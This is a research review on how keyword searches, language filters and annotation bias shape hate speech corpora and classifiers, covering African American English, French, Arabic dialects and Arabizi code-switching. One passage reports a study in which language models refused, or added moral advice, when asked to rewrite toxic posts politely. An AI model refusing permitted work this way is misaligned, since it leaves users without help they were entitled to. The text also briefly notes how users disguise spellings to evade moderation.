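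They generally advise against searching directly for slurs but make an exception for communities that often use reclaimed slurs. A team building a classifier for such a community needs many harmless examples of those words, and a slur search finds them efficiently. The team would still have to get enough abuse that contains no slurs from another source.

### African American English

Some groups use slurs harmlessly more often than others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five Twitter corpora. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in Standard American English. An earlier language model, built from tweet locations and census data, had estimated which variety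 each person used.

The table gives the share of tweets that received each label, with African American English first and Standard American English second. The last two columns cover only tweets that contain the word in the heading.

| Training corpus and label | All tweets | With n\*gga | With b\*tch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson corpus (2017), hate | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
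| Davidson corpus (2017), offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Founta corpus, hate | 11.1% / 6.1% | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
| Founta corpus, abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy corpus, sexism | 8.3% / 4.8% | 14.7% / 10.0% | 96.3% / 94.4% |

Across all tweets, nearly every classifier gave harmful labels more often to tweets in African American English. The gap usually narrowed, and sometimes reversed, when the comparison was limited to tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with n\*gga, the Davidson and Founta classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as hateful slightly less often. The main exception was the Founta classifier on tweets with b\*tch, where the rate was 2.7 times as high for African American English.

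A good part of the disparity comes from how often people use certain words. N\*gga appeared in 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the others. The Founta classifier labelled 91.2% and 93.0% of these as hateful, respectively, so tweets that contained the word and were labelled hateful made up 2.05% of the first group and 0.14% of the second. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is almost two fifths of the total gap of 5.0. For the Davidson classifier, the word accounts for 1.2 of 3.0 points, again about two fifths.

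Sampling helps explain why the classifiers learned such associations. The Hatebase list is long, but some terms common in African American English were much more frequent on Twitter than the rest, so they dominated the search results. As a result, the Davidson corpus over-represents the dialect. By contrast, most of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus attack Muslims. The classifier trained on that corpus labelled only 0.1% of the tweets in African American English and 0.3% of the others as racist, and it would probably miss most racism against Black people.

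Nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse, so the study can't show how many of the flagged tweets were harmless. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also warn that the model that identified the dialect may rely on some of the same words as the classifiers, which would exaggerate the difference.

Annotation also contributes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet. This made the annotators significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The tweets stayed the same, so keyword search can't explain the change.

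The problem persists in classifiers that people still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a popular open model, on text in both varieties. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. We can't tell from these averages how many posts a platform would wrongly remove, because that also depends on the threshold it sets.

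### French and Arabic test cases

Researchers can test for such errors more directly by writing pairs of hateful and harmless sentences that share vocabulary. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends HateCheck, an English collection of such sentences, to ten other languages. Native speakers wrote or adapted the 36,582 cases, and three annotators checked each one. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, and the French ones are in European French.

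The team trained a multilingual model on hate speech corpora in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, with no labelled French or Arabic examples, and then tested it. The table shows how often its classifications were correct.

| Test | Correct answer | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 74% | 77% |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 74% | 75% |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 77% | 61% |
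| Neutral statement about a group | Not hateful | 67% | 44% |
| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 56% | 48% |
| Negated hateful statement | Not hateful | 28% | 18% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 23% | 10% |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | Not hateful | 19% | 10% |

In French, the model classified harmless swearing fairly well but failed on sentences that mention a group next to hostile words, such as "Je ne déteste pas les blacks" ("I don't hate black people"). In Arabic, it flagged more than half of all neutral and positive statements about groups. Its 75% score on implicit derogation is therefore weak evidence that it can detect implicit hate, since a model that flags most sentences about a group will also catch many implicit attacks.

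The name of a group apparently triggers the error, which makes it more like the one about football than a reaction to slurs. Between 32% and 42% of the tweets in the three training corpora are hateful, so the model may have learned to expect hate far too often. But Röttger and colleagues didn't vary how the training data was sampled, and the lack of French and Arabic examples would explain the error equally well. They also left out the English tests on reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so the results can't show whether reclaimed insults in French or Arabic mislead the model.

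### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Current language models do much better on the English HateCheck. According to Sabadin and colleagues, two fine-tuned models and two commercial services in 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of its harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

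Reclaimed slurs cause some of the remaining errors. The models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. When Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group, most of this difference disappeared, because it came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

The models missed hateful statements for a different reason. Two of them, Hy4 and DeepSeek, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Hy4 missed the explicit sentence "Women are just so sickening" but recognised it as hateful when another group replaced women. For 22 of the 30 sentence patterns that Hy4 got wrong in this way, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but cited group membership in at least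 one of the other versions. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

The annotators of older corpora had a similar tendency. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues noticed that their annotators treated racism and homophobia as hate speech but sexism as only offensive. The new models may have learned this distinction from human writing or labels, but the experiment can't show that it came from any particular training corpus or from a keyword search.

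HateCheck is a limited test of current models. Its sentences are short and were written for the test, and they have been public since 2021, so they may be in the models' training data. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* instead tested GPT-5.1 on representative posts.

Real posts with slurs are harder to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on the 300 annotated posts with slurs from Chance and colleagues: four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective, an older toxicity-scoring service. The general models included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so the results describe an earlier generation. Agreement with the annotators' majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance. For the n-word, agreement was near or below zero for almost every system.

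About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers had built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory".

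When Chance and Chang added a statement to the moderation model ShieldGemma's prompt that reclaimed language doesn't violate the rules, its F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 45 to 64. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, so the new prompt didn't necessarily improve its judgement and could cause it to miss more real abuse.

These figures probably overstate how badly the systems would do on ordinary posts. The annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would have at random, which limits how well any system can match their majority label. The selection of posts was also biased. To study errors on slurs, Chance and colleagues took posts from a slur search and older corpora, and kept those that an existing classifier scored as either highly toxic or not toxic.

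Results outside English remain weaker. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a word list to two recent multilingual moderation models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones with similar wording. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

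There is little evidence on how well the newest models detect implicit hate. Only one of HateCheck's 29 English tests covers implicit derogation, so a model could score high overall and still do poorly on it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that Llama 3 and GPT-4 detected implicit hate well without special training, but less well than methods that gave a language model extra data, explanations or a structured argument. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. Both findings show that large language models from before 2025 had difficulty with implicit hate, but not whether the newest ones do.

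In a related test, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite toxic posts politely (*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*). The models refused or added moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the corpus. Only about half of the refused posts from the Davidson corpus contained swearwords, as did about a fifth of those from the HateXplain corpus. The researchers conclude that swearwords matter less than a post's overall toxicity. The percentages alone don't establish this, because swearwords could still raise the risk of refusal if they were rarer in the posts the models agreed to rewrite.

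Their comparison of target groups is stronger because it accounts for the makeup of the corpora. Posts about nationality were 1.6 times as common among the refusals as in the corpora, posts about religion 1.5 times, and posts about gender and sex 0.8 times. The models refused less often in French than in English. Among the French refusals, posts about political ideologies were the most over-represented.

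## Posts that mix English, French and romanised Arabic

Search lists, language filters and annotation guidelines are usually designed for posts in one language. But many people in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon combine Arabic, French and English, according to *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty et al., 2025). The survey lists only two papers with experiments on abusive language in code-switched Arabic and three that present data.

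How people switch languages affects what a search can find. Switching between sentences, or adding a tag such as "wallah" ("I swear"), leaves the phrases of each language intact, but switching in the middle of a sentence can break up a search phrase. For example, a search for "send them home" won't find "send them l bladhom", which ends with the Arabic for "to their country". Arabic speakers also attach Arabic prefixes to foreign words. A Moroccan may write "lmigrants" for "the migrants", which a search for the exact word "migrants" will miss.

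### What happens to one mixed post

The invented post "Had les migrants klab, send them home" means "These migrants are dogs, send them home." It starts in Moroccan or Algerian Arabic (*had*, "these"), switches to French, returns to Arabic for the insult (*klab*, "dogs") and ends in English.

A search for the word "dogs" in English, French or Arabic script won't find a post about migrants that uses "klab", the romanised Arabic (Arabizi) word for dogs. A list of Arabizi insults will find it only if it includes that spelling. A topic query for "migrants" works better, because English and French share that word.

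The post then goes through a language filter, which typically assigns each post a single language. The Arabic word *had* looks like an English verb, and most of the other words are English or French. A team collecting French posts may lose this one because the filter labels it English, and a team collecting Arabic posts may miss it because it contains no Arabic letters.

Programs that look for mixed posts can also make mistakes. Yadav, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Code-mixed Sentiment and Hate-speech Prediction*, tried a common tool, langdetect, on two collections of Slovene tweets. When they checked samples of the tweets it flagged as mixed, only 33% in one collection and 20% in the other were mixed. Related languages share many words (*brat* means "brother" in both Slovene and Croatian), and the tool didn't use context. A tool designed for Hindi and English was right 86% to 90% of the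 time. These figures don't show how many mixed posts the tools missed.

Langdetect also deletes everything except letters before it detects the language. This is a problem for Arabizi, which uses digits as letters. For example, "7mar" ("donkey", a common insult) becomes "mar".

Teams then clean the data, and some deliberately remove mixed posts, as the MLMA team did with most of theirs. If they keep the post, it goes to annotators. An annotator who reads English and French but no Arabic will understand "send them home" but miss the Arabic for "dogs", and may label the post as a blunt opinion about immigration.

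Each step removes a share of what the previous step left, so the losses compound. The table uses only invented numbers, for a platform with 1,000 hateful posts, 100 of which mix languages. Each percentage applies to the row above.

| | Mixed posts | Posts in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts on the platform | 100 | 900 |
| Match the search list | 40 (40%) | 540 (60%) |
| Pass the language filter | 24 (60%) | 513 (95%) |
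| Survive cleaning | 12 (50%) | 487 (95%) |
| Receive the label "hateful" | 10 (80%) | 439 (90%) |

Mixed posts make up 10% of the hate on the platform but only about 2% of the hate in the corpus. A perfect search list would raise their number in the corpus from 10 to 24. Keeping the old list but skipping the language filter and the cleaning would raise it to 32. A team that only improves its search words may therefore be working on the wrong step. To find out, it would have to record how many mixed posts each step removes.

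### How many spellings a word has

Arabizi has no standard spelling. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) asked speakers from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia to write 210 everyday words in Latin letters. The average number of different spellings per word ranged from 3.8 in Lebanon to 6.6 in Algeria. These are low estimates, because each word had only about 13 to 29 answers and more people would have produced more spellings. The paper also cites an earlier count of 69 spellings of *in shāʾ allāh* ("God willing") in Algerian comments.

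Some spellings are much more common than others, which helps anyone writing a search list. Of 20 Moroccan answers for "he said", nine were "9al", eight were "gal", and "qal", "qala" and "qual" had one each. A list with only "9al" would match 45% of these answers, and adding "gal" would raise that to 85%. But "gal" is also an English word for a woman, so the longer list would return many English posts.

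A keyword list from one country may not work in another because romanised spellings differ. Egyptians wrote the sound *kh*, as in *khanzīr* ("pig"), as "5" in 17 of 25 cases, while Moroccans wrote it as "kh" in all 77. The digit 8 stands for *gh* in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, but for *h* in Algeria and Morocco. The Arabic letter *qāf* can appear as 9, q, k, g or 2, or be left out, partly because people pronounce it differently.

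The experiment used ordinary words, and many of the participants were researchers or students. People who write insults may spell them less consistently, especially if they want to avoid moderation.

Arabizi may also be in decline. In all five countries, more participants said their use of it had fallen since they first started texting than said it had risen, and ten Egyptians had given it up. The sample wasn't representative, however. Eleven participants mentioned that Arabizi makes it easier to switch languages because they don't have to change keyboards, so it may last longest in the mixed posts that searches already tend to miss.

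### When a word means something else in another language

The Arabic words *qalb* ("heart") and *kalb* ("dog", a common insult) start with different letters in Arabic script. In Arabizi, or romanised Arabic, people write "heart" as "9alb", "galb", "guelb", "alb" or "kalb", and "kalb" is also a spelling of "dog". A search for "kalb" can therefore return declarations of love as well as insults.

A keyword in one language can match a word with a different meaning in another. The French phrase *en ret\*rd* ("late") contains the exact spelling of an English slur. The French word *sale* ("filthy"), one of the example keywords for the MLMA corpus, also matches English posts about discounts. *Matar* can mean "rain" or "airport" in Arabizi and means "to kill" in Spanish.

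A language filter removes many of these false matches. If a team searches for the English slur "retard", which means "delay" in French, keeping only English posts removes most French complaints about late trains. But the filter also removes posts that mix the two languages. The team can instead keep everything and hire annotators who read both languages, so that the false matches are labelled as harmless and become useful examples.

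### An artificial English-French test

Salaam, Dernoncourt and colleagues tested classifiers on mixed English and French in *Offensive Content Detection Via Synthetic Code-Switched Text* (2022). They made two English-French test sets, along with similar ones for Spanish and German.

The first set, SWAP, has 1,080 sentences. To make it, bilingual crowdworkers took English posts in which earlier annotators had marked the abusive words and translated those words into French. For the second, REWRITE, freelance translators turned 2,000 other English posts into a mixture of English and French, switching wherever they liked. More crowdworkers then rated how natural the sentences sounded, and the team sent back any rated middling or poor for rewriting.

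The team also generated 9,926 English-French training sentences automatically. A program picked out phrases in English posts, a translation model translated them into French, and the program inserted the translations into the original sentences.

The simplest classifier looked for words from Hatebase. The other was XLM-R, a multilingual language model from 2019. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Classifier | Training sentences | SWAP | REWRITE |
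|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase words | None | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| XLM-R | Automatic | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| XLM-R | SWAP | | 0.61 |
| XLM-R | Automatic and SWAP | | 0.58 |

XLM-R did poorly, and on REWRITE it did worse than the word list no matter what data it was trained on. Random guessing scores about 0.50 if half the sentences are offensive.

The word list did badly on SWAP, probably because the translators had replaced English words on the list with French words that weren't on it. But the German list scored higher on SWAP (0.46) than on REWRITE (0.37), so there must be other reasons too. The two test sets also come from different English corpora.

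Salaam and colleagues conclude that their automatically generated sentences can be more useful for training than sentences written by people. That holds for Spanish and German, but for French the SWAP sentences gave the better result, 0.61 against 0.53.

It's hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from the code-switching, because the team reports no scores for the original English posts. XLM-R might have done poorly on those too.

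### Do people switch languages to insult someone?

In SWAP's offensive posts, the switch to French falls on the abusive words by design. In the other posts, the crowdworkers could switch wherever they wanted. The place of the switch therefore depends on the label, and a classifier trained on SWAP could learn that a French word in an English sentence is probably an insult. It could then wrongly flag a bilingual person's "see you demain" as offensive.

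Natural posts seem to work differently. Yadav and colleagues read mixed Slovene posts and found that the foreign words were very rarely the main reason for a post's label. *Code-switching patterns can be an effective route to improve performance* (2020) reports that hateful Hindi-English tweets contain fewer switches on average than other Hindi-English tweets. Switch counts don't show where the switches occur, and neither result is about French, but these findings give no reason to expect that people usually reserve the other language for insults.

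REWRITE avoids this problem but has others. One of its English originals uses "his ass" to mean "he", as speakers of African American English often do. The translator wrote *son cul*, which in French means only the man's backside, and the sentence is labelled "offensive". A bilingual speaker would be unlikely to write it. In one of the sample sentences for English-French SWAP, the translated part is in Spanish. A single printed mistake doesn't show how common such errors are, but anyone reusing the data should check it first.

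SWAP therefore tests whether a classifier recognises French insults in English sentences, but not how well it would handle the mixed posts that people actually write.

### Natural posts in French and other languages

There is very little direct evidence on hate speech in natural English-French posts. Yadav and colleagues had someone check 100 tweets from a French corpus of offensive language, and 11 of them mixed in English. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 6% to 19%. The full corpus of 5,786 tweets probably contains several hundred mixed ones, but the team didn't score classifiers on them separately.

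For Slovene and Hindi, most models did slightly better on mixed posts than on the rest. On Hindi-English tweets, for example, multilingual BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.73 for mixed tweets and 0.65 for the others. Mixed tweets made up about 87% of that corpus, so the models had plenty to learn from. Mixing languages may do little harm when the training data contains enough mixed posts, but filtering and cleaning leave too few.

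ELDA's *Annotated tweet corpus in Arabizi, French and English* (2022) is the first of two larger collections that include French as people write it in multilingual settings. It covers hooliganism, racism and terrorism. For English and French, the collectors searched for each keyword with a language setting and took up to 10,000 tweets for each combination of keyword and language.

The collectors needed another method for Arabizi, so they took the 1,000 most frequent words from existing Arabizi data and searched for tweets from Morocco, Tunisia and Algeria that contained these words or the collectors' keywords. Searching for ordinary words handles the spelling problem well, since a tweet only has to contain one familiar spelling, and it doesn't favour any kind of insult.

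But the collectors kept only tweets with at least five Arabizi words. The invented post about migrants has two, so they would have excluded it. They would also have excluded most tweets that combine a French or English sentence with a short Arabic insult, which is one of the most interesting kinds of mixing.

The corpus has 585,163 tweets, and ELDA also offers about 8,700 of them as a "hateful" subset, with 1,209 in English, 3,938 in French and 3,585 in Arabizi. The team selected the subset from the annotators' topic and opinion labels and from tweets that contained insults. A tweet without slurs therefore had little chance of being included, even if the first search had found it. The subset makes up 2.7% of the Arabizi tweets, 1.5% of the French and 0.6% of the English, but these figures aren't estimates of prevalence because each language had a different search.

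The second collection is the Cameroonian corpus by Onana, which contains messages from January to June 2025. Many Cameroonians use Camfranglais, which combines French with English and local languages. Three native speakers, mostly students at the University of Yaoundé I, labelled each message, which solves the problem of annotators who can read only half a post. They also gave reasons for their decisions, so other researchers can check whether an annotator reacted to a local slang word or to the whole message. The corpus description doesn't include the number of mixed messages, so a team that wants to test classifiers on Camfranglais would first have to find them.

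### Algerian comments and Arabizi

Guellil, Adeel and colleagues (2021), in *Sexism detection*, collected mixed posts without matching their words. They searched YouTube for videos about women, using feminine words such as those for "beautiful", "stupid" and "dog", and chose 335 videos by hand. They then downloaded all 373,984 comments and drew 5,000 at random for labelling. Because the search words had to match only the video, comments could be in Arabic script, Arabizi, French, English or any combination. The choice of videos still matters. One was a radio programme about unfaithful women, which probably attracts a different kind of sexism than a video about women in politics would.

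Three native Arabic speakers labelled the comments, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. This removed 24% of the labelled data and left 3,798 comments, 792 of them hateful.

The team deleted some mixed comments unnecessarily. Annotators could mark a comment "0" for not hateful or "w" for unrelated to women, which also counted as not hateful. One viewer thanked a channel in French and then asked God in Arabizi to have mercy on the martyrs. One annotator marked this comment "0" and the other two marked it "w". All three had judged it not hateful, but the team deleted it because the marks differed. The team also deleted comments in one language for this reason, and the paper doesn't report whether mixed comments were deleted more often.

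The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.86. The score would probably be lower on the full 5,000 comments, because removing every comment the annotators disagreed on makes the test easier.

Classifiers that detect offensive Arabizi from some countries may miss it in text from another. In 2023, researchers combined 7,383 Arabizi posts from Algeria and Lebanon and trained several models to detect the offensive ones. Two models pretrained on large amounts of Algerian or Moroccan text reached a macro-F1 of 0.96. When the researchers tested these two on 133 hateful Egyptian sentences in Arabizi from Multilingual HateCheck, they detected 4% and 12%. Multilingual BERT, which scored 0.92 on the Algerian and Lebanese posts, detected 15%.

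Part of this collapse may come from the artificial style of the HateCheck sentences. But the models also missed well-known Lebanese obscenities in the original posts. Only 194 of the 1,526 offensive examples there were Lebanese, which may be too few to cover the dialect's insults.

Another option is to convert Arabizi to Arabic script before classification. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on mixed language, cites an experiment on Arabizi sentiment that scored 76% F1 with automatic conversion and 78% with manual conversion. However, "kalb" can mean "heart" or "dog", and converting it to the wrong word could turn an affectionate comment into an insult.

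### Can a classifier learn from each language separately?

The lack of mixed posts in training corpora would matter less if models trained on separate English, French and Arabic posts worked well enough on mixed ones. Experiments with other languages give some evidence that this kind of training can work.

In *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, Niederreiter and Gromann (2025) trained three versions of XLM-R to mark abusive words and tested them on German rap lyrics, many of which include English. The version trained on separate German and English sentences had an F1 of 82.7, compared with 72.4 for the version trained on German alone and 59.2 for the version trained on mixed sentences.

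The comparison suggests that plenty of good examples in each language can be more useful than a few artificial mixed ones, but it doesn't prove that mixed training data is worse. The mixed version was trained on only 250 sentences, compared with about 1,800 for the bilingual one. Those 250 came from the artificial German-English data by Salaam and colleagues, which may be a poor preparation for real lyrics. The comparison also covers only explicit abuse, and the lyrics test had just 131 sentences.

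Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) ran a larger experiment on natural Hindi-English tweets. A search for keywords and hashtags about politics, protests and riots returned 112,718 tweets, from which the corpus creators selected 4,575 mixed ones (about 4%) by hand. The table shows the best F1 for hateful tweets with each kind of training data.

| Training data | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Mixed tweets only | 0.54 |
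| English posts only | 0.54 |
| Posts in single languages, including Hindi | 0.60 |
| Mixed tweets plus Hindi and English posts | 0.63 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Hateful tweets made up 36% of the test set, so a program that called every tweet hateful would have an F1 of 0.53. Training on English data alone gave a score barely above that.

The Hindi result is more encouraging, particularly because the Hindi training posts were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, while most of the test tweets were in Latin letters. Mazumder and colleagues suggest that the Hindi posts helped because the test tweets were mostly Hindi and came from the same culture. Although neither experiment tested this, by analogy posts in Arabic script might help a classifier with Arabizi, and Moroccan posts should help more with Moroccan Arabizi than English posts.

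Mazumder and Anil cautiously conclude from the wider literature that training data in separate languages is a useful supplement but rarely does as well alone as labelled mixed data. A team that wants to detect hate in mixed posts will probably need some mixed posts for training, and it certainly needs naturally occurring ones for testing.

### Results from 2026

The evidence from 2026 comes from other language pairs or other tasks. For hate speech, *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) compared English texts with Tamil-English versions of the same texts. The system used multilingual BERT, trained on English, to allow a text, flag it or send it to a human reviewer. The researchers set the thresholds for these decisions on English texts and kept the same thresholds for the Tamil-English versions.

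The system's decision changed in 26.5% of the 3,017 pairs. Mixing languages reduced the share of hateful texts that the system allowed from 4.0% to 1.1%. But it also raised the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged from 6.9% to 10.4% and the share of texts sent for review from 13.8% to 29.7%, which made more work for reviewers.

Each pair has the same content, so differences in subject or prevalence can't explain these changes. But a program generated the mixed versions, and the team discarded about a quarter of the initial set for poor quality or wrong labels. The classifier is also several generations old, so the experiment provides little evidence about current models.

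In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) mixed Romanian news sentences with English, French, German or Italian. Without special training, two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5 mini, detected satire with macro-F1 scores of 68.1% and 69.5%, while older open models scored between 37% and 55%. However, satirical news is very different from insults in Arabizi, and edited Romanian sentences don't have five competing spellings for the same word.

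## Standard Arabic, dialects and the choice of search words

A team searching for posts in Arabic script does not have to handle the Latin spellings of Arabizi, but it still has to choose between search words in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in the regional dialects. Social media contains both, often in the same post. Charfi, Besghaier and colleagues (2024) quote a hateful tweet in *Hate speech detection with ADHAR* that begins in MSA ("they are not Arabs but Berbers") and goes on in a North African dialect to say that having them as neighbours is no honour.

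Arabic speakers use formal and everyday varieties for different purposes (diglossia), so the variety used in a search affects the kind of posts it returns. A search in Modern Standard Arabic tends to return headlines, religious texts and formal arguments, while a search in dialect tends to return chat, jokes and quarrels. The choice affects both the harmless and the hateful posts in a corpus, and it matters most for insults. *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022) reports that the vulgar words in its tweets are mainly dialectal. Those tweets came from a search for emojis rather than words, so a dialectal word list can't have caused this result.

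### Insults that stop at a border

The force of an insult can differ even between neighbouring countries. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. *Zaʿrān* ("thugs") is a strong insult in Lebanon but a weaker one in Syria. *Shabbīḥa*, the name for militias loyal to the Assad government, is loaded in Syria but may mean little to a Lebanese reader.

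Some words have completely different meanings in different dialects. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the harmless example of *qarʿa*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A riskier example is *yaʿṭīk il-ʿāfya*, "may God give you health", which people in Beirut or Amman say to thank a worker. In Morocco *ʿāfya* means fire, so the same phrase sounds like a curse.

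Dictionaries don't help researchers find insults that people invent for a particular rivalry. Algerians call their country the land of a million and a half martyrs, after the dead of the war of independence. One of the search phrases for ADHAR replaces "martyrs" with "idiots". Every word in the phrase is ordinary, and only someone who knows the original slogan would think of searching for it.

### One word, many written forms

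Arabic writers attach "and", "so", "the", "to" and "with" to the following word. The word *aḥmaq* ("fool") can stand alone or follow "and" or "so", and in each case it can also carry "the", "with the" or "to the", which makes 3 × 4 = 12 written forms. Many people leave out the small sign above the first letter, which doubles the number to 24. A search that matches only exact words will find one of them. The feminine and the plural drop the first letter, so they need their own entries.

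Dialects attach even more prefixes and suffixes to a word than MSA does. "I don't like them" is two words in MSA, *lā uḥibbuhum*, but Egyptians can write it as one, *mabaḥibbuhumsh*, with the negation split between *ma-* before the verb and *-sh* at the end. A search for the MSA phrase will not match the Egyptian form.

Searching for a string of letters anywhere in a word solves the prefix problem but also returns harmless words. *ʿAbd* means "slave", and some people use it as a slur against Black people. It is also the first part of Abdullah, Abdelrahman and many other names, so the search would return many posts that only mention someone with such a name. An exact search has the same problem, because people often write these names as two words.

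Software can remove some spelling variation by treating similar letters as one and deleting the strokes that people use to stretch a word. Deliberate disguise is harder to undo. Elswah's interviewees described getting past moderation by replacing letters with numbers, adding spaces and leaving out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters. Readers can still follow the text, but a search for the normal spelling won't find it.

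### Two lists on the same subject

Suppose a team wants to collect hate speech against migrants in Morocco. Its MSA list contains *muhājirīn* ("migrants"), *tarḥīl* ("deportation") and *ʿūdū ilā bilādikum* ("return to your country"). Its Moroccan list contains *ḥmār* ("donkey") and *sīru f-ḥālkum* ("clear off"). The posts in the table are invented and given in translation.

| Post | Variety | Hateful | Found by |
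|---|---|---|---|
| "The ministry presents its housing plan for migrants" | MSA | No | MSA list |
| "Migrants are destroying our identity" | MSA | Yes | MSA list |
| "Clear off, you've filled up our country" | Moroccan | Yes | Moroccan list |
| "You donkey, you forgot my birthday" | Moroccan | No | Moroccan list |
| "These people bring nothing but filth" | Moroccan | Yes | Neither |

Each list finds one of the three hateful posts, and the two lists have no results in common. A classifier trained on the MSA results would learn to tell hateful arguments from news, while one trained on the Moroccan results would learn to tell threats from teasing.

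Translating the MSA list into Moroccan wouldn't fix this. A literal translation of "return to your country" is correct Moroccan Arabic, but it may not be what an angry person types. The MLMA team had the same problem with "go back to where you came from".

MSA and the dialects are more likely to share nouns for groups than insults or whole phrases. Moroccans also say *muhājirīn*, so a search with the MSA list would have found the third post if its writer had named the target. Topic queries are therefore attractive for Arabic, as long as the team accepts that they return a lot of formal text.

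### Searching for the names of religious groups

Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2018), in *Are they Our Brothers?*, collected tweets that mentioned one of six religious groups, with 1,000 training tweets per group. *Exploratory Arabic Offensive Language Dataset Analysis* (2021) counts 2,762 hateful tweets among the 6,137 in the published corpus, or 45%. Group names are neutral words, so the search could find hateful tweets that contained no slurs.

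The results also depend on the names used as search words. A later paper by the same team, *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019), reports that a tweet containing the Arabic word for Jews had a 60% chance of being hateful, so a classifier could do well on this corpus by treating the word itself as a warning sign. The most common words in the harmless tweets include "sincerity", "Ibrahim" and "dead", which suggests that these tweets include many prayers and religious quotations. If so, formal religious language may have become a sign that a tweet is harmless.

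Nobody labelled the tweets by variety, and later descriptions disagree. Ousidhoum found that the corpus was mostly in MSA. *Let-Mi* (2021), which presents its own corpus of misogynistic Levantine tweets, calls this one multi-dialectal. Zaghouani and Biswas (2025), in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis*, list its dialect as Saudi, but they also list its size as 9,316 tweets, so they may have confused it with another corpus. The first two descriptions can both be true, because group names are the same in MSA and the dialects.

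Researchers still use similar methods to measure hate, and gaps in the keyword list matter even more for that purpose. ISD's *Religious and Sectarian Intolerance in Jordan Digital Sphere* (2026) used a list of hateful keywords to collect posts from X between September 2024 and September 2025. The think tank describes the targeted hate it found as significant but limited. A small number of matches could mean that Jordanians post little sectarian hate, or that they express it in words that aren't on the list.

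### Following Lebanese politics

L-HSAB, the Levantine corpus from 2019, has 5,846 tweets. Descriptions of it differ on whether its creators followed political accounts or searched for keywords. This may be because they did both, as Zaghouani and Biswas mention both methods and list search words such as "refugee" and "Druze".

Either method could produce a corpus dominated by mentions of a few people. Haj Ahmed and colleagues counted more than 1,000 mentions of the politician Gebran Bassil, about 250 of Lebanon and about 200 of Wiam Wahhab, another politician. If each mention of Bassil came from a different tweet, he would appear in about one tweet in six.

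Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the corpus is biased towards Lebanese Arabic. The counts are better evidence of its subject than of its dialect, because Syrians also had reasons to write about Bassil, who was Lebanon's foreign minister at the time and pressed for Syrian refugees to return home. The conclusion is still plausible, since Lebanese politics mostly interests Lebanese people.

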